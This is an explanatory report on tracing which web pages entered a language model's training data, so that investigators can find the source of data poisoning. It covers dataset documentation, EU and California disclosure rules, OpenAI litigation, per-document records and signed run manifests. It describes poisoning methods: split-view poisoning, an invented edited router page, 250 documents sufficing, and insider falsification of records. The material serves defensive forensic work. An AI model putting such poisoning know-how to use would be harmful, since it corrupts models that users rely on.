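"Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al.) includes questions that are well suited to dating data. It asks when the builders collected the data and, separately, when people created it, because a recent crawl may contain old news articles. It also asks whether the builders kept the raw data. For datasets that link to outside content, the paper asks whether anyone guarantees that the content will stay the same, since split-view poisoning exploits the lack of such a guarantee.

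The end of the collection period is usually the most useful date. The start date is a poor guide to a page's age, because a crawl that began in 2020 can contain a page from 2005. An end date is much less useful for a URL-list dataset, whose users may download the images years later.

### How often builders give dates

Many dataset cards leave out dates. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four hosting sites. The table shows how often they found the information an investigator would want.

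| Information on the dataset's page | All 100 datasets | The 25 on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| How the builders collected the data | 53% | 52% |
| When they collected it | 19% | 4% |
| How they processed it | 39% | 32% |
| Updates to the dataset | 38% | 100% |
| How they manage older versions | 0% | 0% |

The 4% for Hugging Face represents a single dataset. The researchers read only each dataset's download page, so they may have missed dates given in an accompanying paper. Hugging Face has also grown enormously since the study first appeared in 2023.

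Builders mostly supplied the information that the hosting site's form asked for. Every dataset on two of the sites had a licence, for example, but fewer than half of those on Hugging Face did. Adding a required field for the collection period would be fairly easy and would probably produce many more dates, although nobody would necessarily check them.

*AdaQE-CG* (2026), which presents a system for writing cards automatically, reports that existing data cards are fullest on technical details, including how the builders collected the data, and weakest on privacy, legal questions and limitations. The detail on collection is somewhat encouraging for investigators, but a completed collection section may still contain no dates.

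An investigator who starts from a misbehaving model must also find out which datasets to look up. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable lists of the components of models on Hugging Face and found that dataset declarations were among the major gaps. If a model's documentation doesn't name a dataset, even an excellent card for it is little help.

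### Croissant and file hashes

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, released it in 2024. A Croissant file can list each file in a dataset with its download address, format and SHA-256 hash. An extension adds fields for how and when the dataset's builders collected the data and how they processed it.

The hashes can help establish which version of a dataset a developer had. If someone saved the Croissant file in 2024, an investigator can hash the developer's copy and compare the results with the hashes in the saved file. A mismatch doesn't show which document changed, because one file may hold millions of them. For a dataset such as LAION-5B, the hash would cover the list of image addresses, so it would still match even if every image at those addresses had changed.

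Some Croissant files don't contain usable hashes. Hugging Face generates Croissant files automatically, and the example in its documentation has a link to a GitHub discussion instead of a hash. The entry with that link describes a whole repository, which has no single file to hash. Hugging Face shows SHA-256 hashes for large files on those files' own pages, so an investigator may have to collect them there.

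NISO, a US standards organization for libraries and publishers, plans to develop a metadata model for provenance and attribution in AI systems (NISO, 2026).

### The Data Provenance Initiative

Builders often combine old datasets into new ones, and information about the original sources gets lost. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of academic and independent researchers supported by a Mozilla fund, tries to recover that information.

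*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the initiative's first audit, which covered 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining. The researchers gathered what GitHub, Hugging Face and other sites reported about each dataset, then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself. Volunteers also read roughly 500 academic papers to find where the text originally came from.

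The hosting sites' licence information was unreliable. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to datasets, gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The researchers reduced that share to about 30%. They also found that the licence shown was more permissive than the correct one for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Contributors had often misread the licence for the accompanying code as covering the data.

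The licence errors suggest that investigators should also be careful with other details on these sites, such as sources and dates, although a wrong licence doesn't affect whether a dataset contains a poisoned page. The problem seems to persist. In *Tiny model, full provenance*, a blog post about an Apache Software Foundation project, Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026) still describe licence information for training data as missing, wrong or impossible to verify.

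Even careful tracing sometimes failed to identify a dataset's sources. Wikipedia was a source for 14.6% of the datasets in the 2023 audit, but another 7.0% contained text from web pages that the creators had not identified.

The Initiative later extended the audit to speech and video. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) covers 3,916 datasets from 659 organizations (3,717 of text, 95 of speech and 104 of video). Annotators traced each dataset to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of code repositories, websites and papers. By volume, 21% of the text had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% had at least one source with non-commercial restrictions. Often this was because a commercial AI model had generated the text and its owner's terms limited use of the output.

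Suspect content in a fine-tuning dataset may never have been on a web page. If a model generated it, investigators may find no capture of it, and the model can be hard to identify. For 15.0% of the datasets with generated text, the researchers could establish only that the creators had used some version of ChatGPT.

The audits are good for tracing where a dataset came from. If an investigator finds suspect text in a fine-tuning dataset, the Initiative's records may identify the parent dataset, its creators, and other collections that include it. The investigator can then search the parent dataset and ask its creators what they kept.

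The Initiative did not design these records for dating individual pages. In the first audit, the "time of collection" field gives the date the creators published the dataset. If nobody has updated the dataset since, this is a reasonable latest date for the text, but the text could be years older. The two audits also mostly cover fine-tuning data for text models, while most crawled pages enter a model through pretraining.

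### A history of crawler permissions

The Initiative's other large study concerns pretraining data. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined about 14,000 web domains behind three corpora built from Common Crawl. They give these dates and sizes:

| Corpus | Dates of the crawls | Web domains |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 | 15.9 million |
| RefinedWeb | 2008 to February 2023 | 33.2 million |
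| Dolma | May 2020 to June 2023 | 45.2 million |

In the invented router case, the bad firewall advice appeared on the help site in June 2026, so given these dates, none of the three corpora can have taken it from there. The investigator should still check that the developer used the same version, because the Allen Institute has since released another Dolma dataset, used for Olmo 3, with web pages up to the end of 2024.

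The study mainly examined how website owners' permissions had changed. The researchers used the Wayback Machine to collect each site's robots.txt file and terms of service for every month from January 2016 to April 2024. They then calculated the share of each corpus that came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the AI or archiving organizations the study tracked. Across the three corpora, this share rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. For the largest and most important domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

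Newer figures count websites rather than text, so they aren't directly comparable. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites fully blocked Common Crawl's crawler in August and September 2025, and 10.6% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

An investigator can use a site's permission history to judge whether a crawler is likely to have captured its content. If the site began blocking Common Crawl in January 2024 and the suspect content appeared in 2025, Common Crawl probably never captured it from that site. The evidence is weaker for other crawlers, because obeying robots.txt is voluntary. Monthly records can also miss a short period when the site allowed crawling. Some publishers also license articles to AI developers, who might receive them without crawling the site.

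### The EU's public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission released on 24 July 2025. Under the law, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so developers don't have to list individual pages or works.

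The template's section on web crawling is the most relevant to an investigator. If a developer crawled the web itself or paid someone to do so, it has to give:

- the names of the crawlers;
- the months when collection began and ended;
- how the crawlers behaved, including how they treated robots.txt files;
- the kinds of websites they visited;
- the top 10% of domains, ranked by the amount of content collected. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

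With the crawler names, a site owner can search old server logs for visits during the stated months. The domain list can confirm that a developer collected something from a large site, but it's much less useful for small sites. If a crawl covered as many domains as C4, a list of the top 10% would include about 1.6 million domains and omit more than 14 million. A developer that is a small company would list only 1,000, or about 0.006% of the total.

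These fields don't cover datasets that other people built. A developer that trained on FineWeb would name it in a separate section on public datasets, and the investigator would have to look up FineWeb's own records. The template requires developers to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for a type of content, such as text. They can describe the rest in general terms. A dataset below that threshold could still contain enough malicious documents to poison a model, since 250 were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

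The obligation to publish summaries has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish them for models that were on the EU market before the obligation began. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowing. Uuk (2026) notes criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

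### How good the first summaries were

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft that was not labelled as an EU summary.

The researchers assessed each document with up to 242 checks, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. They scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave more important checks more weight. They then combined the results into a transparency score, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness score, which covers how easily readers can find and understand the information.

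| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

A developer can fill in a field without answering the question, as Microsoft did in its document. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

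A summary can score highly without containing much detail. Bria AI scored 100% for its section on crawled data, but it had little to disclose because it had trained the model only on licensed data. The method also measures how well a developer completed the form, without comparing the answers with the training data, so a summary could receive an A and still give the wrong months.

The search took place before enforcement began, so the results may not reflect what large developers publish now. Blankvoort and colleagues also had trouble finding summaries, since the law doesn't specify one place to publish them. They suggest that the AI Office create a central website and that developers keep old summaries available. Old summaries would be particularly useful to an investigator, who needs the one for the model version under investigation.

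### California's training data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used, including their sources or owners, approximate size, and any cleaning or processing. The law covers most systems available to Californians that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022.

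The required items include the period when the data was collected and the date when the developer first used each dataset. The date of first use has no direct equivalent in the EU template and could be quite useful. For example, a dataset first used in March 2025 can't explain strange behaviour that users reported in 2024. But the law doesn't require crawler names or a list of domains, and it leaves developers considerable room to decide how much detail counts as high-level.

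### Comparing the level of detail

The documents rarely provide enough detail to identify a page. FineWeb's record for each document is included in the table for comparison.

| Record | Dataset | Domain | Page | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset card | Sources, version and sometimes dates | Sometimes | Usually only examples | No |
| Croissant file | Files, often with hashes | Not required | Not required | Not required |
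| The Initiative's dataset audits | Creators, parent sources and publication date | Sometimes | No | No |
| *Consent in Crisis* | Crawl dates for three corpora | Permissions for about 14,000 domains | No | No |
| EU summary | Names of larger public datasets | Top domains from the developer's own crawling | No | No |
| AB 2013 summary | Sources, collection period and first use | Not required | No | No |
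| FineWeb's document fields | Crawl name | Yes | Full address | Time and record identifier |

### Whether better documentation would settle a case

Suppose the developer in the invented router case published an accurate and complete EU summary. The captures show that the firewall advice appeared on the help site between 2 June and 29 June 2026. If the summary says that the developer's crawling ended in May 2026, its crawler can't have collected the advice during that period, so the investigator can check the public datasets instead of the developer's crawl.

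If crawling continued until June 2026, the summary doesn't show whether the crawler stopped before or after the site owner added the advice, because the template requires only the month. If crawling continued until September, the crawler could have collected the advice, but the summary provides no evidence that it did.

If the help site were on the domain list, the investigator would know that the developer had collected something from it, but not which pages. A list of page addresses would show that the developer had collected the router guide. But the guide's address served normal instructions in May and the firewall advice in July, so the investigator would also need the capture time, and preferably a hash or the stored text.

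A summary can also be wrong, and an incorrect end date could lead an investigator to rule out a source that was used. The investigator should first look for evidence that supports the stated dates. A single request from the developer's crawler in a server log from August 2026 would cast doubt on a summary that says crawling ended in May, but wouldn't disprove it, because the crawler might have been collecting data for a later model.

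Better cards would therefore save investigators a lot of time, mainly by ruling out sources. To confirm that a particular page was in the training data, investigators would still need document-level records like FineWeb's.

### Why developers disclose so little

Developers give several reasons for keeping their training data private. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Others argue that the choice of data is a trade secret, and xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025 partly on those grounds.

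Mahari and colleagues suggest two more reasons. Crediting thousands of sources properly takes a lot of work, and copyright lawsuits have made disclosure riskier. A detailed list could also help attackers choose which websites to buy or edit, although public datasets such as LAION-5B already give them plenty of targets.

Critics reply that developers don't have to reveal much in the summaries. The EU template leaves out individual works, and the Commission designed it with business confidentiality in mind. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that the good summaries from small organizations show that developers can meet the requirement. Longpre and colleagues point out that poor documentation also harms other developers, who must either give up usable data or accept legal risks they could have avoided.

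The small organizations' summaries are good evidence that the work is feasible, but weaker evidence about the legal risk. Bria AI used licensed data, and the Swiss and Hugging Face projects set out to be open, so disclosure was probably less risky for them than it would be for a company facing copyright lawsuits over its own crawling.

A regulator or an independent auditor investigating poisoning could check one address in a developer's records without publishing the rest, which would deal with most concerns about trade secrets. This would work only if the developer had kept records detailed enough to search, such as the dataset versions and processing steps that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends logging.

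## Why developers cannot reconstruct what they scraped, and what to record

An auditor with full access to a developer's files may still be unable to tell whether a suspect page was in the training data. Most tools for managing datasets track whole files or collections rather than individual documents. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) reports that the link between each document and its source is lost before a dataset reaches the people who train the model. Developers could preserve that link by keeping a short record for each document and a list of the files that each training run used.

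### How the history gets lost

Developers can save storage by deleting raw pages after extracting the text. In Common Crawl's August 2026 release, the stored responses average about 44 kilobytes per page after compression, compared with about 3 kilobytes for the extracted text. But without the raw page, nobody can check what else was in the HTML or repeat the extraction.

Sometimes the text disappears too. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it had made from pirated books. *OpenAI's proposed reply reveals more on Books 1 and 2 datasets* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes a March 2024 letter in which OpenAI's lawyer said the company had stopped using them in late 2021 and deleted them in about mid-2022. OpenAI had not yet found any copies, and was gathering information about the contents to offer a substitute. This may be unusual. In a court order that LegalReader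 quotes, the judge notes that these are the only training datasets OpenAI says it has deleted.

Developers can also keep text but lose the record of where it came from. In 2024 the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, said that OpenAI had accidentally erased evidence its lawyers had spent more than 150 hours collecting. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI recovered most of the data, but not the folder structure or file names. The Times said this meant it could no longer use the files to show where its articles had entered the training data. OpenAI disputed this account. The erased files were search results, not the training data itself, but a developer who strips the URLs and dates from a corpus creates much the same problem.

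Overwriting is harder to notice, because the database still looks complete. Suppose a developer's crawler saved the invented router guide in April 2026, when it had normal instructions, and then overwrote that copy with the July version, which had the bad firewall advice. The developer's files would suggest that a model trained in May was trained on the bad advice, when its training data contained the April version.

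Developers can also lose the code that produced the data. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) includes an audit of 5,000 records for testing a defence against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a text to take control of an AI system. Nearly two-thirds of the records were copies of other texts inside one of five standard wrappers. The corpus did not show which text each copy came from, and nobody had kept the script that made the copies. The researchers still matched 3,240 of the 3,281 copies to their originals by removing the wrappers and comparing the texts.

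That worked because the wrappers left the original wording intact. It would be much harder if a language model had rewritten the text, as happened with some of the training data for an industrial purchasing model. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a corpus of about 100 billion tokens, including 20 billion tokens of transformed text. The developers' records do not show whether a transformed text replaced its source or was added alongside it. Someone who removed a bad page from the corpus could not rule out that a rewritten copy remained.

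A developer who starts from somebody else's dataset also inherits its gaps. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) found that a few filtered versions of Common Crawl are in frequent use. General text makes up about 60 billion tokens of the *IndustryLLM* corpus, and its developers include the names and versions of the component datasets among the details needed to trace it.

The last gap is between the corpus and the model. The *IndustryLLM* figures cover the text that the developers kept but don't show which text each phase of training used, and the final manifest's hash is unavailable. The developers are unusually open about these problems, and companies that publish nothing about their data may well have the same ones.

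### Searching OpenAI's training data in court

The copyright litigation against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to find particular documents even when the data survives. A US judicial panel combined twelve cases in a Manhattan court in April 2025. The publishers involved assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

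In February 2024, the Times asked OpenAI for a list of every item in its training datasets. That September, OpenAI told the court that it did not "currently have tools to search [the training datasets] efficiently". It offered a "sandbox" instead, a room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided. The plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. After they lost their search results in November, they negotiated for three more months over searches that OpenAI would run itself.

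In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the Times and the Daily News, asked the court to penalize OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI could search its data all along and had already searched for their articles. They rely on an OpenAI representative's April 2026 testimony, but the public filing redacts most of it. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history".

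The court does not appear to have ruled on that motion by early December 2026. It also has not decided whether training on copyrighted works is lawful. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked the judge in September to settle that question without a trial.

If OpenAI's 2024 statement was accurate, one of the largest AI developers could not quickly look up a document in its own training data. The plaintiffs contend that it could, which would mean the delay had other causes. A searchable list of addresses would have quickly shown which pages came from the publishers' own sites, but finding copies on other sites would still have required searching the text.

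### A record for each document

Seven fields are enough to connect a document to its source and its place in the training data. The examples below continue the invented router case.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Address | The full address of the router guide, including any tracking codes |
| Fetch time | 18 July 2026, 13:27:04 UTC |
| Hash of the raw response | SHA-256 of the page body |
| Hash of the extracted text | SHA-256 of the text that the pipeline produced |
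| Snapshot name | Common Crawl, July 2026 |
| Pipeline version | Version 4.1 of the code and settings |
| Position in the corpus | File 312, row 88,410 |

FineWeb already publishes most of this information for each document. The main additions are the two hashes and the pipeline version.

It would also help to record the addresses of any duplicates the pipeline removed, and a hash of every rejected document with the reason for rejecting it. The developer could then distinguish pages the crawler never fetched from pages a filter discarded.

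Each training run needs its own manifest, which should list the data files and their hashes, the mixture weights, and the random seed (the number that determines how the software shuffles the data). Someone responsible for the run signs the manifest with a secret key, so that others can detect later changes.

Dividing the text into tokens can break the link again. Training software usually packs the tokens from many documents into one long file with no record of where each document came from. Xue's tool, OriginBlame, saves the source and token count of each document in the order in which the software packs them. Suppose the first three documents have 900, 450 and 1,200 tokens:

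- Document 1: tokens 1 to 900
- Document 2: tokens 901 to 1,350
- Document 3: tokens 1,351 to 2,550

If a training step reads tokens 1,001 to 2,000, the developer can work out that it used parts of documents 2 and 3.

### What it would cost

A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes. For a corpus of 10 billion documents, slightly more than Olmo 3's web data had after the removal of near-copies, one hash for each document takes:

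32 × 10,000,000,000 = 320,000,000,000 bytes, or 320 GB

At about 3 kilobytes per page, the compressed text would take about 30 TB, so each set of hashes adds about 1%. If an address averages 100 bytes, all seven fields take about 190 bytes per document, or 1.9 TB in total. Developers reject more documents than they keep, but a hash for each of the 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers started with would take only about 8 TB.

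Keeping the raw pages takes much more storage. At 44 kilobytes each, 10 billion pages would take up about 440 TB. For pages from Common Crawl, a developer can rely on the public WARC files, as long as Common Crawl keeps them. The developer's own crawls have no public copy, so their raw pages are the most worth saving.

Making the records also takes processing time. When Xue tested OriginBlame on 219,555 Wikipedia pages, it slowed processing by 1.3% to 4.0% with Hugging Face's dataset software and by 2.1% to 19.0% with Datatrove, another data-processing library. The slowdown may differ on a web-scale corpus, which is far larger.

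### Tracing a bad answer

Suppose a developer has trained two models, A in August 2026 and B in October. Users report that model B tells them to turn off their firewall before resetting a router. The developer searches its corpus for the advice and finds three documents:

| Document | Source | Fetch time (UTC) | Snapshot | Pipeline | Corpus file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help site | 18 July, 13:27 | Common Crawl, July | 4.1 | 312 |
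| 2 | Mirror site | 9 August, 06:15 | Common Crawl, August | 4.2 | 1,907 |
| 3 | Help site, with tracking codes | 2 September, 21:40 | Developer's own crawl | 4.2 | 2,050 |

The developer downloads the original captures of documents 1 and 2 from Common Crawl, hashes the page bodies and compares the hashes with those in its records. The hashes match, so the archived pages are the ones the pipeline processed. For document 3, the developer has to check its own saved copy.

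The developer then looks up the three files in the run manifests. Model A's run used files 1 to 1,500, which include only document 1, and model B's run used files 1 to 2,100, which include all three documents. The data order shows that model A's training stopped before it reached document 1, while model B trained on all three, starting at step 41,200.

So model A did not train on any of these copies. The developer can also search the records for the help site's address and find four more pages that the original text search would have missed because they give similar advice in different words.

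### What each field is for

Removing any one item from the records would leave a different question open:

| Missing item | Question that the records can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Address | Which site served the page, and did other pages from that site get in? |
| Fetch time | Did the crawler visit before or after the edit? |
| Hash of the raw response | Is the archived page the one that the pipeline processed? |
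| Hash of the extracted text | Has this document changed since the pipeline produced it? |
| Snapshot name | Which release or purchased dataset supplied the page, and who else received it? |
| Pipeline version | Which code and settings let the page through? |
| Position in the corpus | Which training file holds the document? |
| Run manifest | Which models could have trained on it? |

A developer can sometimes recover missing information in other ways. If the fetch time is missing, it could compare the hash of the raw response with the hashes of archived captures, but this works only if an archive has a copy. It could also find a document's position by searching the corpus, if the corpus still exists. For Common Crawl pages, the payload digest is also worth recording. It adds 20 bytes per document and lets the developer find the capture in the URL index even if the address is missing.

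The address is especially important for output like Poison Fountain's, which Zhang and colleagues could trace only through crawl records. A developer that discarded the addresses it crawled would have no practical way to find such pages.

### Guidance from security agencies

The 2025 guide to AI data security from CISA and its partners recommends much of this. It advises organizations to track where data comes from in a signed database that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Each dataset should have a digital signature when it arrives, and anyone who revises the data should sign the new version. If a developer permanently crops or resizes an image, the result should become a new entry. This would prevent the overwriting problem in the router example.

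The guide also recommends checking the database at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the database for changes.

The advice is not binding, and the agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that use AI in their operations. It is also less useful for crawled pages than for curated datasets, because a crawled page has no trusted original to compare with. A developer can sign what its crawler received, but the signature won't show whether the page was already bad. For crawled data, the agencies suggest trusting content only when it appears on many separate sites, which might exclude a lot of accurate but obscure material.

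### Tools in use and tools on paper

Small research projects already keep detailed records. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a 3.1-billion-word corpus of Polish text from before 1918 and language models trained on it. The developers saved a SHA-256 hash for each of the 298,102 documents they crawled, and checked the corpus against these hashes before later steps. Each cleaning step produced a report with its settings, its inputs, the time and a hash of the script. Each training run had a manifest with the random seed and hashes of the data files. Together, these records form a nearly complete chain from crawl to model, though the project is much smaller than a commercial one.

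Other projects cover part of the chain. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of DeepSeek-V4 models, describes manifests for five stages from training to evaluation. The developers stored one copy of each manifest beside the files it describes and another in a central registry, so losing one copy would not break the chain. *AcroMELD* (2026), which presents a model for reconstructing PDF forms, describes saved models tied by hash to the data index, settings and code. This prevents a model from becoming separated from its data unnoticed, though the developers acknowledge that it doesn't make an experiment correct.

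For code, Software Heritage's identifiers already provide some of the needed provenance information. They are computed from the content and lead to its repository, commits and authors. The CodeCommons project uses them to attach source and licence information to code for training language models, according to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*.

Software companies have broader tools for recording how they build a product. With in-toto, someone signs a statement about a particular file, for example to record which inputs went into it. SLSA is a framework for protecting the build process, and Sigstore handles the signatures. A *bill of materials* lists a product's components, and the CycloneDX format has a version for machine learning.

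*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes combining these tools for AI. A developer would sign a statement for each model that lists the versions and hashes of its datasets, the sampling rules and the training code. Before anyone used the model, software would check this evidence and allow, quarantine or block the model. The individual tools exist, but the researchers have not yet tested the combined system.

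Tan and colleagues also point out that SLSA and Sigstore largely leave out where training data comes from. Model signing, which NVIDIA already uses for its software catalogue, can show that a model file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not what the model learned from. Listing the source as just "web data" in a bill of materials would add little.

### Proving what a model trained on

A manifest only shows what the developer says it used. An auditor would normally have to repeat the training to check that claim directly, which is too expensive for a large model. One alternative is a training log that Liu and Sharma tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

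*Zero-knowledge proofs* let someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data that went into it. A developer could publish the root of a hash tree of its dataset, then prove to an auditor, without showing the documents, that it trained the model on exactly that data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents proofs of this kind for fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than pretraining. It also discusses earlier research on checking whether particular records were in training data that a developer can't share.

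These proofs are still research tools, and they depend on honest records of the data. A proof could show that a model trained on document 1, but not that the help site ever served it.

### Privacy and requests for deletion

A permanent record seems to conflict with people's right to have their data deleted. Even if the record leaves out the text, a web address in it may contain someone's name. A hash can also reveal a short or predictable text, because anyone who guesses the wording can hash it and look for a match.

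A developer without records may be unable to find the data it has to delete. In Xue's test, deleting whole datasets removed up to 101 times as much data as the request required. With a record for each document, the figure fell to 1.3 times. OriginBlame requires a record of who wrote each text, which is easy to get for Wikipedia edits and harder for an ordinary web page. To find everything from a particular site, though, a web address is enough.

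The developer can delete the text and log when and why it did so. It may also have to delete the address and hashes if they identify someone. An investigator would then know that a document was missing, but not what it contained.

The dispute over ChatGPT conversations shows the difficulty of keeping full text as evidence. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, even if users or privacy laws required it to delete them (Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). OpenAI's formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Keeping private conversations poses a greater privacy risk than keeping training pages, but even for training pages, a record of hashes and dates would usually reveal much less than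 a full archive.

### Records as evidence against the developer

Developers may also reasonably worry that good records will help people sue them. US law allows damages of $200 to $150,000 for each infringed work, depending partly on whether the infringement was deliberate. If a court awarded even $200 for each of the 10.8 million works in the OpenAI litigation, the total would be $2.16 billion.

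Courts have also given developers conflicting guidance about keeping data. One judge faulted Anthropic for permanently storing pirated books. In the separate OpenAI litigation, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang treated the deletion of Books1 and Books2 as possible evidence of deliberate infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025) describes this as a dilemma in which developers can be faulted whether they keep data or delete it.

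Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' communications about the deletion. Judge Sidney Stein reversed that order in February 2026, as Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* explains. His ruling protected the lawyers' advice but did not establish that deleting training data is safe.

A record of addresses and hashes avoids part of the problem because it doesn't contain the books or articles themselves. It can also help a developer show that a disputed work was not in a particular model's training data. But if a developer did copy protected works, accurate records will make that easier to prove, so some companies will probably not keep them unless a law or an important customer requires it. Once a company expects a lawsuit, US law generally requires it to preserve relevant evidence, including any of these records it already has.

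### A dishonest insider

An employee who poisons a dataset might also be able to change the records. Signatures make this riskier, because each change points to the holder of a particular key. Outside timestamps make it harder to rewrite old entries. If separate teams sign the crawl records and the run manifests, one person can't alter the whole chain.

An auditor can compare a random sample of records with Common Crawl's public captures. If an insider had falsified 1% of the records, a sample of 500 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one falsified record. If only 250 out of 10 billion were falsified, the chance would be about 1 in 80,000. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to poison the models, so random checks can't rule out a small attack.

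Complete checks are better where possible. Software can confirm that every row in the corpus has a record, that every text matches its hash, and that the training files match the signed manifest. These checks would detect documents that someone added or altered later, but not a false page that an insider who controlled the developer's crawler entered with a matching hash from the start. To detect that page, the auditor would need evidence from outside the company.
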